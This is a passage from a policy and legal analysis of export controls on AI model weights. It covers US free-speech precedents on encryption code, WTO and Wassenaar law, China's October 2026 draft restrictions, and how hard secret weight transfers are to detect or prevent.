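The engineer Philip Karn had already tested that distinction in 1994. He asked the State Department whether he needed a license to export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook that prints the source code for several encryption methods. The department let him export the book without one but required a license for a diskette with the same code. Karn sued and lost in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), the judge assumed that the code was speech but found that the government objected to what the code could do,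 not to any idea it expressed. Karn also argued that foreigners could already get the code from the book or the internet. The judge called this a disagreement with the President's foreign policy and refused to consider it.

As a graduate student, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he needed a license to publish it. He sued, and in 1997 District Judge Marilyn Hall Patel held that the Commerce Department's export rules were unconstitutional, partly because they singled out encryption software. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, she barred the government from enforcing them against anyone who wanted to use, discuss or publish Snuffle, but suspended her order during the appeal.

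The Ninth Circuit agreed with her by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). It held that encryption source code is speech because cryptographers use it to explain their ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that source code is different because it can control a computer, but the majority answered that speech does not lose its protection just because it also does something useful. The majority also found that the license requirement was a prior restraint, meaning that people needed official permission before they could speak, and American courts are especially suspicious of such requirements. The dissenting judge thought that exporting encryption code is more like conduct than speech, because most people who receive the code want to use it rather than read it.

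EFF, the digital rights group that backed Bernstein, wrote in 2026 that its challenge to the encryption controls helped establish the principle that "code is speech". But the 1999 opinion is not binding precedent, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it later that year when it agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel. In January 2000, before the rehearing took place, Commerce relaxed its rules. Exporters could now post publicly available encryption source code without a license if they notified the government, and could sell many finished products after a single review. Bernstein continued his case against the new rules, but a judge dismissed it in 2003 because the government was not threatening to enforce them against him.

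The Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000) is a better precedent for developers. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code, and that a government restricting it must show that the harms are real and that the restriction would directly reduce them. That is a stricter test than the judge in Karn's case applied. But the court sent the case back for a lower court to consider the new rules, and never decided whether the license requirement was constitutional.

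### Are weights speech?

Snuffle's source code fits on fewer than four printed pages, and a trained programmer can follow it. Reading out a model's 400 billion weights at one per second would take about 12,700 years and teach the reader almost nothing. In an April 2024 Lawfare article, Rozenshtein argues that weights are machine-readable instructions, unlike the source code in the encryption cases. Nobody writes the weights, because the training process sets their values.

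A developer could reply that object code is just as unreadable as weights and may still deserve protection. *Junger v. Daley* (1998), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, calls source code and object code "essentially interchangeable" because a computer can easily turn one into the other. The judge ruled against Junger, but after the appeal this point could help developers, because if source code is speech, the object code made from it might be too. The Ninth Circuit left that question open. The argument does not carry over well to weights, because there is no readable version that a computer can quickly convert into weights. To produce them again, a developer would have to repeat months of training.

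Other arguments for protection are based on what goes into the weights. Another Lawfare article argues that language models are a special case because they are models of "pure speech", and that courts should protect them as strongly as speech itself. In *AI + 1A*, Bartholdi (2026) compares developers to editors because they choose the training data, the model's objectives and its guardrails. He relies on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a Supreme Court case about how social media companies choose and arrange their users' posts.

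The comparison with editors would be a strong argument against a law dictating what opinions models could express, but it is a weaker one against an export license, which restricts where copies of the weights can go and not the developer's choices about the model. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* accepts that courts should strike down a law barring AI systems from criticizing the government, but it treats weights as tools for expression, which get less protection than speech. The law professor Peter Salib argues that even a model's outputs are not best understood as anyone's protected speech.

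The best argument that the First Amendment protects weights is probably that they aid scientific exchange, since researchers study them to learn how models work and to check each other's results. The Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla led a comment to the government warning that export controls on publishing weights might "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". But being useful to scientists does not make something speech. Requiring a biologist to get a license before sending a colleague dangerous bacteria is not censorship, even though the sample would help research.

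Weights on their own seem closer to a product than to a text, though a court might still protect a researcher who publishes them. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the question unsettled but still recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system. This is sensible because a court that finds one part of a licensing system unconstitutional may block other parts too. In Bernstein's case, the judges refused to edit the regulations line by line and upheld an order that covered encryption devices and technology as well as source code.

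### What the government would have to prove

Suppose BIS refuses to let a US lab send its weights to the Polish telephone company, and the lab sues. If the court decides that weights are not speech, the government only has to show that the refusal is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose. National security would almost certainly be enough.

If weights are speech but the government is restricting them for what they can do, courts apply intermediate scrutiny, usually the test from *United States v. O'Brien*, a 1968 case about a man who burned his draft card. The restriction must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and must not burden speech more than that interest requires. A control based on training compute fits this test fairly well, because it applies regardless of the content of the model's output. Under the approach in Junger's case, the government would also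 need evidence that models above the threshold pose a real danger, and the lab could respond that foreigners can already download a similar model. A judge who followed Karn's case would not consider that response.

Courts apply strict scrutiny when the government restricts speech because of its content, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. The June 2026 letter is easier to challenge on this ground than the Diffusion Rule was, because officials worried that Fable 5 would give users instructions for exploiting software flaws, which is a concern about the content of its output. The government could still win. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court applied a demanding test to a ban on giving expert advice to foreign terrorist groups, and upheld the ban largely because the Court deferred to officials'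 assessment of the danger.

### Deadlines, standards and court review

A license requirement for speech can also be unconstitutional because of its procedure, even if the government has good reasons for restricting the speech. In the leading case, *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a state board had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court required the board to decide within a short, fixed time and the courts to rule promptly. The censor also had to go to court and prove that the film was unprotected, though some later opinions have dropped this last requirement for certain kinds of license. Officials must also follow clear standards, so that they cannot use the public interest as a pretext for refusing people they dislike.

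The encryption rules failed for several reasons. Officials could refuse a license whenever an export seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, but the President had no deadline. A refused applicant could not appeal to a court.

The Diffusion Rule made it clearer who needed a license, because it used a compute threshold and a published list of countries. But it gave a Polish company little guidance on how to overcome the presumption of denial. Applications had the same 90-day limit, the President again had no deadline, and ECRA rules out ordinary court review. So if weights are speech, the rule had most of the faults that the Ninth Circuit found in the encryption controls.

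The government has a better answer to these objections than it had in 1999. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), a case about park event permits, the Supreme Court held that a content-neutral licensing scheme does not need all the Freedman safeguards, though it still needs clear standards and effective court review. A compute-based rule might therefore survive without strict deadlines, but the lack of court review would remain a problem.

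The June 2026 letter would do worse on every point because it had no end date, no standard for restoring access and no route to a court. It also restricted hosted access, which is closer to speech than a file of weights because it gives readers written answers.

Anthropic could also have claimed retaliation, which does not depend on weights being speech. The government may not punish a company for what it has said, even by using a lawful power. Anthropic would have had to prove that its dispute with the Pentagon led to the letter, and Sacks denied that it did.

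BIS could fix some of these problems itself by publishing its criteria, giving reasons for a refusal and setting a firm deadline. Only Congress could restore ordinary court review. If a license were granted automatically when the deadline passed, the risk would be greater for weights than for films, because nobody can recall exported weights. A safer version would let the refusal stand but guarantee the developer a quick hearing, where the judge could examine classified evidence in private.

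### Why publishing gives a stronger claim

A university group that posts its weights alongside a paper is sharing research with anyone who wants it, while the lab dealing with the Polish company would be selling a trade secret to one customer, under a contract that forbids the customer to share it. Private communication can be protected speech too, but the lab's transaction looks like the sale of a product. Even the Ninth Circuit distinguished between stopping the flow of scientific ideas, which it considered a grave threat to free speech, and controlling encryption products.

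The Diffusion Rule exempted open weights, so it avoided the stronger First Amendment claim that a rule against publishing them would face. *The Open Weight Paradox* describes the protection for code as a constitutional barrier to such restrictions. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

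The government could still try to justify a ban on publishing a particular model by claiming an emergency. In the 1971 case over the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, two Supreme Court justices wrote that the government could block publication only if it would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". The damage from publishing dangerous weights might well be irreparable, but the government would find it harder to show that the damage was certain and immediate, because someone would first have to use the model to cause harm. The government's best precedent is from 1979, when a federal judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. A model that reliably explained how to build such a weapon would be a similar case.

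### American and foreign users

Users may have their own claims, because the First Amendment also protects the right to receive information. Bartholdi argues that this right lets Americans encounter ideas from any source, including an AI model. This argument would be of little use against a control on exporting closed weights, because Americans could still use the hosted model.

In June 2026, by contrast, Americans lost access. The government could argue that the letter never required this and that Anthropic chose to cut them off. That argument is weak if officials knew the company had no other way to comply, but a user would have to prove that they knew.

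Foreigners living in the United States also have free speech rights. A French student in Boston could therefore argue that the letter kept information from her because of her nationality. If she used Fable 5 from Paris, she would have no such claim, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign citizens abroad have no rights under the US Constitution. But Anthropic could argue that the letter restricted its own right to speak to her. The Ninth Circuit accepted this reasoning in Bernstein's case, noting that his right to speak was at stake, not foreigners' right to listen.

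### The Berman Amendment

The Berman Amendment, which Congress passed in 1988 and widened in 1994, bars the government from using IEEPA to restrict "informational materials," directly or indirectly. The government can bar Americans from most trade with Iran, for example, but it cannot use IEEPA to stop them from selling Iranians a novel. In 2020 two federal judges relied on the amendment to block restrictions on TikTok, because the app carries its users' videos and messages.

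The Treasury protects only material that already exists. A model's answers resemble publications more than its weights do, but they may not be protected because they do not exist until a user asks for them. Congress also excluded from protection items that the export statute of the time controlled for national security reasons, so sensitive technology has never been fully protected.

The Berman Amendment does not generally bind BIS, because it limits only the powers that IEEPA grants. Exporters had a stronger argument in the 1990s, when Congress had let the older export statute lapse and the President kept the EAR in force under IEEPA. Karn cited the amendment in a second round of his lawsuit. Since 2018 the EAR have had their own statute, ECRA, which applies the amendment's limit only to controls under section 4817, the provision at issue in Legion LegalTech's suit. A lab could therefore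 invoke the amendment if the Treasury used sanctions to stop it from selling weights to a foreign company, but it would have to rely on the First Amendment itself if BIS blocked the same sale by putting weights back on its control list.

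## How do international law and China's controls treat model weights?

The Polish telephone company in the earlier examples has no First Amendment rights, but Poland and the United States both belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO). WTO rules forbid most export restrictions and require members to treat each other equally. If those rules cover weights, a three-tier country list conflicts with both principles. The United States would cite national security in its defense, and a ruling against it would have almost no practical effect. China has complained to the WTO about American chip controls, but in October 2026 it proposed its own export restrictions on frontier models. The Chinese draft does not sort countries into tiers, and it would let developers publish their weights with little more than a filing.

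### What WTO law forbids

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) governs trade in goods. Article XI forbids members to restrict exports by any means other than duties, taxes and charges, and it mentions export licenses by name. A licensing requirement is a restriction unless officials must grant a license to everyone who applies, so a requirement with a presumption of denial clearly is one.

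Informal government pressure can also violate the rule. In 1988 a GATT panel ruled against Japan for monitoring companies' prices and pressing them not to sell semiconductors abroad below cost. No Japanese law banned such sales, but the panel found that the pressure worked like a ban. If the GATT applied to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, the White House's request that the company limit them to approved partners could be an export restriction by the same reasoning, even though OpenAI was legally free to refuse.

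Under the most-favored-nation rule in Article I, a country that makes exporting to one destination easier must do the same for like products going to every other WTO member. Under the Diffusion Rule, a German telephone company with a secure data center could receive weights without a license, while its Polish competitor needed one and could expect a refusal. The rule sorted companies by the country of their headquarters, and most Polish buyers have theirs in Poland. The United States would therefore have a weak defense if it argued that License Exception AIA distinguished between companies rather than countries because a German company could have kept its copy in Warsaw.

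### Are weights goods or services?

The GATT obligations apply only to goods. A drive that holds a model's weights is a good and passes through customs. If the lab sends the same weights over the internet, it is unclear whether the GATT applies. WTO members have disagreed since the 1990s about whether it covers downloaded software, films and books. In 1998 they agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, but they did not settle what such transmissions are.

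A full copy of the weights is much like a good, because the buyer keeps it, runs it without the seller's help and could pass it on. The argument against classifying it as a good is that the file has no physical form and the buyer usually gets only a contractual right to use it. Classifying it as a good seems better, because a rule that protected weights shipped on a drive but not the same weights downloaded would depend entirely on the method of delivery. No WTO panel has decided whether weights are goods. Hosted access is a service on almost any view, since the customer receives only the model's answers.

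If weights are services too, the Polish company's position is much worse. The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) has no general ban on export restrictions. Its most-favored-nation rule protects foreign services and their suppliers, but the Polish company would be complaining as a customer.

The June 2026 letter gave allied countries even weaker grounds for legal complaint. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), businesses and government users in those countries had no contractual remedy when they lost access. The letter also treated all foreign countries alike at first, so no government could claim that Washington had favored another.

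### The security exceptions

The GATT (Article XXI) and the GATS (Article XIV bis) both have national security exceptions. The GATT exception lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", but only if the action relates to nuclear materials, to arms or other supplies for a military establishment, or to a war or "other emergency in international relations". The GATS exception is similar, but it covers services that provision a military establishment and does not mention the arms trade.

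The United States has long maintained that the words "which it considers" mean that the state invoking the exception alone decides whether it applies. In 1949 Czechoslovakia complained that American export licensing discriminated against it in favor of Western Europe, an objection close to one Poland could make to the Diffusion Rule. The other GATT members rejected the complaint by a large majority, and several thought that each country had to be the final judge of its own security.

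A WTO panel interpreted the exception for the first time in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019). Russia had stopped Ukrainian goods bound for Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan from crossing its territory by road and rail, and it refused to let the panel examine its reasons. The panel held that it could review the case and that whether an emergency exists is an objective question. Ordinary political or economic disputes do not qualify. An emergency requires armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state, and the state must have acted during the emergency.

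The panel left the rest largely to the state, subject to good faith. A state chooses its essential security interests, but it must describe them well enough to show that they are genuine. The less the situation resembles war, the more detail it must give. The measure must also be a plausible way of protecting those interests. Russia met these requirements easily because its relations with Ukraine had involved armed conflict since 2014.

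In December 2022, panels decided five cases in which the United States had invoked the exception, and ruled against it in all five. Four of the cases, brought by China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye, concerned the steel and aluminum tariffs of 2018. The United States pointed to a worldwide surplus of steel, but the panels held that an emergency must be at least comparable to war in its effect on international relations. The fifth case concerned an American rule requiring goods from Hong Kong to be labeled as originating in China. That panel required a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations between members. It accepted that US concerns about the loss of freedoms in Hong Kong were serious, but found that relations had not become that bad, partly because the two sides still cooperated and traded in other areas.

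### A three-tier list before a panel

If the United States restored its 2025 country list for weights and the EU brought a case over Poland's place in the middle tier, the United States could not point to an emergency with Poland, a military ally. It would have to cite its relations with China and argue that weights sent to Poland might end up in China. Article XXI does not explicitly require the emergency to involve the country harmed by the measure, and Russia's restrictions also affected trade with Kazakhstan.

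BIS could easily meet the plausibility test by pointing to the favored countries' measures against diversion. The EU could reply that its members apply a common regulation on dual-use exports and that Germany was on the list, but the United States would only have to show that its choice was plausible.

An emergency would be harder to establish. A panel that followed the 2019 ruling might accept the tension between Washington and Beijing as one, but a panel that followed the Hong Kong ruling probably would not, because the two countries still trade heavily. The United States could also argue that the weights might indirectly supply a foreign military. That argument would be persuasive if the buyer were a contractor for the Chinese army, but much less so if it were a company that wanted the model to answer questions about phone bills. The bottom tier is therefore easier to defend than the middle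 one.

China challenged American controls on these grounds in December 2022, when it filed a WTO complaint (DS615) over the restrictions on advanced chips and "related services and technologies". The United States agreed to consultations but said that WTO dispute settlement is unsuited to questions of national security. No panel ruling has been reported.

If the United States lost such a case, it could appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked appointments to it. A panel's report is not binding while an appeal is pending, so an appeal now suspends the ruling indefinitely. The United States appealed the 2022 rulings in January 2023, and they have had no legal effect since. Without a binding ruling, the WTO cannot authorize the winner to retaliate with tariffs. Even a binding ruling would not compensate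 the Polish company, because WTO remedies do not cover past losses.

A case against China might get further. China and the EU have both joined an arrangement under which WTO members settle appeals by arbitration, while the United States has stayed out. In 2014 the Appellate Body also upheld a ruling against China's export quotas on rare earths (metals used in magnets and electronics), and China removed the quotas the following year.

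### The Wassenaar Arrangement

Allied governments coordinate their export controls mainly through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which has 42 member states. It began in 1996 as the successor to a Cold War committee that had restricted exports to the Soviet bloc. The members agree on a list of weapons and a list of dual-use items. Each member then adopts the lists in its own law and decides its own license applications. The arrangement is not a treaty, and a member that refuses a sale cannot stop another member from making it.

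The dual-use list has no specific entry for model weights. Since 2013 it has covered some hacking tools, including software specially designed to generate or deliver "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's defenses. A general-purpose model may be able to write such programs, but its developer did not specially design it for that. A model trained solely to break into computers would be more likely to be covered.

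The arrangement's dual-use controls do not cover technology and software in the public domain, meaning anything made available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Copyright restrictions alone do not take an item out of the public domain. Weights posted under the MIT license fit the definition because anyone may copy and share them, but weights that a lab gives to 50 companies under a duty of confidence do not. A separate exclusion for generally available software applies to products sold over the counter to anyone, so it would not help a lab that negotiated each sale.

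Wassenaar members can add weights to the list only by consensus, and Russia is a member, so agreement is unlikely while relations with Russia remain as they are. Section 4817 would require the State Department to propose adding weights after the agencies had identified them, but Russia could veto the proposal. Some allies, including Britain, Japan and several EU countries, have put quantum computers and advanced chip-making equipment on their national lists without waiting for Wassenaar, and they could do the same for weights.

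### A country list that divides the EU

EU law limits how far European governments could help the United States enforce the distinction between member states on BIS's favored list and those left off it. EU law does not bind the United States, so it could not have made BIS put every member state on the list.

The EU has a common trade policy, and all but a short list of the most sensitive dual-use items can move between its members without authorization. The EU's treaties also forbid members from restricting exports to each other, with a narrow exception for public security. A German company that had received a copy of a frontier model under AIA might have wanted to give it to its Polish partner. EU law would have given German officials no reason to object, but American law would have treated the transfer as a reexport requiring a BIS license. If Germany had promised Washington to block such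 transfers, it would have had to justify the promise under the public security exception.

The German company would still have had good reason to obey BIS, which could have cut it off from American technology. The EU has a blocking statute that forbids European companies from complying with certain foreign laws, but the American laws it covers are sanctions on countries such as Cuba and Iran, not the Export Administration Regulations.

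Labs might also have violated EU rules against geo-blocking, which stop sellers from refusing business customers because of the member state they are based in. The rules allow a refusal that EU or member-state law requires, but not one that American law requires. They cover only terms offered to the public, so they would hardly apply to the negotiated sale of a frontier model's weights. They could apply if the United States imposed country tiers on a hosted service with standard terms.

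### Other countries' controls

The UK, the EU and Japan have no known export control aimed at frontier model weights. All three control transfers of listed technology by email or download but exempt published information. They can also require a license for an unlisted item if the exporter learns that it is meant for certain weapons or military uses. A British lab could therefore sell a copy of its model to a Brazilian bank without a license, but might need one if the government warned it that the buyer was working on missiles.

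The EU defines an export more broadly than the United States does. The EU regulation covers software or technology that a company makes available electronically to someone outside the EU, as well as files it sends. If weights were on the EU's control list, a lab in Paris would need permission before letting an engineer in Turkey open them on a French server.

The EU regulates frontier models under its AI Act, which presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must assess and reduce the model's risks and protect it against theft. These duties concern the sale and safety of models in Europe, and they don't restrict where a developer that meets them may send the weights.

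### China's draft restriction

China's government promised both openness and control during 2026. In a single speech in July, President Xi Jinping encouraged open source and then asked for "security and controllability" (Webster, 2026). *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concluded in August that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two.

In Announcement No. 48 of October 16 (Ministry of Commerce of China, 2026), China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of those that Chinese companies may not export or may export only with a license. Of these, 23 concern AI, and the rest are in biomedicine and solar power. The AI entries cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing.

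Under the draft, a large model would be restricted if it met any one of these tests, according to Rong (2026), in *China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World*:

- its training took 10^26 operations or more
- it has 2 trillion parameters or more
- its capability ranks among the top ten in the world

"Restricted" means an exporter needs a license. Under China's general rules on technology exports, a company first asks for permission to negotiate, and the authorities have 30 working days to decide. Once the company has a contract, it applies for the license.

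The draft would also control models based on their training data. Exports of a model trained on what Chinese law calls "important data" and then used to provide a service would be restricted, and exports of a model trained on "core data", the most sensitive class, would be banned. According to Yuyuan Tantian's *What Is the "Chinese AI Ban" About?* (2026), a commentary from a state-media account, these limits would apply to models of any size. Exporting AI that generates and mutates malicious code would also be banned, while exporting AI that helps find software vulnerabilities would require a license.

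A Ministry of Commerce spokesperson (2026) gave security reasons for the AI entries, such as attacks on critical infrastructure and the need to keep AI under human control. Rong puts more weight on ownership and describes Manus, an AI agent developed in China. The company behind it moved to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and in December Meta announced that it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese regulators prohibited the deal in April 2026, and Manus abandoned it in August. The draft controls fit both explanations, since they also cover solar panel technology, which is of little use for attacking infrastructure.

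### The registration duty

The license requirements are still a draft, but exporters have had to register since October 16. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, anyone exporting a listed technology must first file an entry in the commerce ministry's online system. The entry lists the exporter, recipient, destination, technology, intended use and expected price. The requirement also covers exports that were already under way on October 16.

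The duty applies when a company transfers ownership of a technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. The last case would cover a sale like Manus's if the technology was still in China. The ministry can also require registration in other cases by sending a notice. These notices resemble BIS's is-informed letters, but the company only has to make a filing. The announcement does not say that an exporter must wait for approval.

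CCTV News' transcript of the spokesperson's answers (2026) adds that exporters must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. This is easy for the developer of a model with 3 trillion parameters, but a developer whose model ranks around tenth in the world would have to guess.

The public could comment on the draft until November 15. There is no reported final version, so the registration duty still applies and the license requirements have not taken effect. Yuyuan Tantian reports that lawyers who took part in the consultations are mainly waiting for more detailed guidance. The ministry had consulted research institutes and leading companies before October, and the same lawyers say it changed several AI entries as a result.

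### How the draft compares with entry 4E091

| | US entry 4E091 and related rules (2025) | China's draft (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Status | BIS stopped enforcing it in May 2025 and removed it in November 2026 | Registration in force; licenses proposed |
| Main test | 10^26 training operations | 10^26 operations, 2 trillion parameters or a place in the world's top ten |
| Training data | Irrelevant, except for data written by another model | "Important data" leads to a license requirement, "core data" to a ban |
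| Weights already published | Not covered | Not covered |
| First publication of weights | Not covered | Automatic license |
| Hosted access | Not covered | Not covered |
| Company's own servers abroad | No license for companies from 19 listed places, under security conditions | Automatic license if the risk is "relatively controllable" |
| Copy for a foreign company | No license for secure facilities of companies from listed places; otherwise a presumption of denial | License, with no country tiers |
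| Foreign staff at home | License, with broad exemptions | Not mentioned |
| Weights trained abroad | Covered if trained on US-controlled chips | Covered if restricted technology leaves China |

The two governments chose the same compute threshold, but the Chinese draft would catch more models because any one test is enough. The parameter test matters most for mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their weights for each token. Rong counts DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 1.6 trillion parameters, which is its total size, so the test presumably counts all the weights and not just the active ones. Take a model with 2 trillion weights, of which 50 billion are active, trained on 40 trillion tokens. Its training compute is

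C ≈ 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25,

about an eighth of the threshold. Entry 4E091 would have ignored it, but the Chinese draft would restrict it. The number of parameters is easy to check, since anyone with the file can count them, but it is an even rougher guide to capability than compute is.

The ranking test comes closer to what regulators care about. It could cover a small model that learned most of its ability through distillation from a larger one, whereas the American rule needed complicated provisions to count the larger model's compute. The test also wouldn't need updating as models improve, because a model drops out of the top ten when better ones appear. But rankings vary by benchmark, and neither Rong nor Yuyuan Tantian says which benchmark the ministry would use.

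Entry 4E091 exempted closed models trained with less compute than it would take to match the best open one. The Chinese ministry promises only to remove outdated technologies from the catalogue over time. Baidu's closed model ERNIE 5.0 has more than 2 trillion parameters, according to Rong, so it would stay restricted even if anyone could download a better model.

Neither government restricts hosted access. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the proposals cover the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through programming interfaces. The spokesperson also excluded apps, websites, software sold as an online service and lightweight versions that run on a customer's own device. Baidu would need a license to sell the Polish telephone company a copy of ERNIE 5.0 to run near Frankfurt, but not to let the company use the model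 over the internet.

A German buyer would need a license for the same copy. Yuyuan Tantian emphasizes this difference, contrasting American rules that sort countries with Chinese rules that it says use objective technical criteria. The ministry says the revision targets no country. The written rules support both claims, but officials still decide each license application, and without published tiers outsiders cannot easily tell whether those officials favor some countries. The ministry also promises easier exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025. If weights are goods, giving those members better terms than other WTO countries would raise the same objection under Article I of the GATT as the American tiers do.

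### Open release and Kimi K3.1 Pro

The draft covers open release, but only when a model is first published. It excludes technology already in the public domain through open source or academic papers. A developer publishing a restricted model for the first time would need a license, but the ministry says that the license would be automatic and that exporters could "basically" proceed as soon as they had filed. Caixin's *China Restricts or Bans Exports of 40 Technologies* (2026) makes the same distinction between models that are already open and future releases.

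DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows how the exclusion works. Rong places it among the world's top ten, so it would meet the ranking test despite having fewer than 2 trillion parameters. But DeepSeek had already published the full weights under the MIT license, so the restriction would change nothing for people who use them.

Even an automatic license is more than the United States required in 2025, when an American developer could publish weights without telling anyone. Chinese officials would learn of a release before it happened, and they could later make the license harder to get without creating a new control. Models trained on core data presumably would not qualify, since their export would be banned. For now, though, the rules make it much easier for a Chinese lab to publish its model's weights than to sell one private copy, as was also true under the Diffusion Rule.

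Moonshot, a Beijing company, tested the temporary arrangements within weeks by releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23 and publishing the weights on November 4, while the draft was open for comment and the registration duty was in force. The model almost certainly meets the parameter test, because Woodward and Rogoyski put its predecessor, Kimi K3, at 2.8 trillion parameters, and People's Daily's *Chinese Large Models Lead the Global Open-Source Ecosystem* (2026) calls K3.1 Pro the largest open model in the world.

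Moonshot did not need a license, because no license requirement had taken effect. It probably did have to register, since publishing weights under an open license permits people abroad to use them. Yuyuan Tantian reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered without difficulty by October 23 and gone ahead with open releases and overseas licensing. No public record shows whether Moonshot registered, but nothing suggests that officials objected. People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, praised the release in a November 21 article celebrating more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models. Under the draft, K3.1 Pro's published weights are now in the public domain, so companies abroad need no approval from Beijing to download them.

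## Can a government detect and stop forbidden transfers?

If the United States put entry 4E091 back on its control list, established AI companies would probably comply. Detecting a secret transfer would be much harder, and a license requirement does little to stop theft.

Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, shows how large a file officials might have to look for, though its own weights are open. Developers often store weights at reduced precision to save memory. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per weight, the file takes up

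(2.8 × 10^12) × 0.5 = 1.4 × 10^12 bytes,

which is 1.4 terabytes. A line that carries 10 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed for a data center, can send it in

(1.4 × 10^12 × 8 bits) ÷ (10^10 bits per second) = 1,120 seconds,

or about 19 minutes. The file never passes a customs post. Exporters of physical goods usually have to enter the details of a shipment in a government database before it leaves, but this duty does not cover electronic transmissions.

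### Why chips are easier to police

Chips are much easier to find than weights. A cluster of 30,000 H100s fills a large building and draws more than 20 megawatts. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how inspectors can visit a data center, read the serial numbers on a random sample of chips and compare them with export records. An auditor can also direct a live video tour, or tell the owner at short notice to send back a few chips. Another method measures how quickly a chip responds to servers at known locations. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a fast enough response proves that the chip is near the server.

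These methods work because a chip can only be in one place. Copying weights leaves the original where it was, so an inspector who finds the file on the Polish telephone company's server can't tell whether there are copies elsewhere. Officials could use the file's digital fingerprint, a short number computed from its contents, to recognize an exact copy. But they would first have to find the copy, and its fingerprint wouldn't match if anyone had changed the weights.

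Chip inspections can also fail. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three men, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of its servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the men allegedly showed inspectors non-working replicas with serial-number stickers in place of the missing servers, and one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Someone who secretly copied a model's weights would not need a replica, because the original would still be there.

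### Why companies would mostly comply

A lab that sells its weights to the Polish company signs a contract, receives a payment and probably sends engineers to help install them. Many people know about the sale, and any of them could report it. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective ways of checking what AI developers do. Both companies also have a lot to lose, so the lab would very likely apply for a license.

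BIS can attach conditions when it grants a license. It could specify where the buyer stores the weights and who has access, forbid the buyer from passing them on, and reserve the right to inspect. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 podcast discussion of the Diffusion Rule, Lennart Heim of RAND called the rule's security requirements for weights unprecedented. He pointed out that thieves who get the weights don't need the chips that trained them, so chip controls lose much of their value if the weights are poorly guarded.

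Labs already have a commercial reason to guard their weights. The US government relied on a similar incentive in October 2022, when it let companies release certain chip and advanced-computing technology to Chinese nationals in the United States without a license. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*, the Commerce Department's inspector general later found that BIS had no program for assessing whether companies' internal controls worked and had declined to act on an earlier recommendation to reduce the risk of leaks.

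A lab's commercial incentive to protect its weights is also weaker than the public interest in security. A lab whose weights leak loses a trade secret, but it does not suffer all the harm if a foreign intelligence service uses them for cyberattacks. Its incentive fades once it has a better model to sell, even though the old model is still as dangerous.

### How well developers protect weights

The government can make guarding the weights against theft a condition of an export license or license exception, but it can't impose that condition on a lab that has neither. Storing weights in Virginia, for example, was not an export, so the Diffusion Rule's security conditions for facilities abroad did not apply to that storage.

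Most discussions of weight security use a scale that RAND published in 2024. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues define five security levels according to the attackers that a developer could probably stop:

- Level 1: amateurs
- Level 2: professional criminals looking for easy targets
- Level 3: organized cybercrime groups and insiders
- Level 4: routine operations by the most capable state hacking agencies
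- Level 5: those agencies' top-priority operations

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the security company Irregular, summarizes a report that the company's chief executive co-wrote. According to the summary, the team identified 38 distinct ways to attack weights and estimated which attackers could use each one.

Outsiders know little about any developer's security level. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, says nobody has stated it publicly. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists weight security among the elements of twelve companies' policies, but a policy doesn't show that the protections work.

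The companies' targets are mostly below level 5. According to AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks developers' safety practices, Google DeepMind recommends levels 2 to 4, depending on what a model can do. It reserves level 4 for models that can do AI research with almost no human involvement, and gives few details of how it would reach that level. Anthropic says it has implemented a standard that should make it "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", a claim that doesn't cover the most capable attackers.

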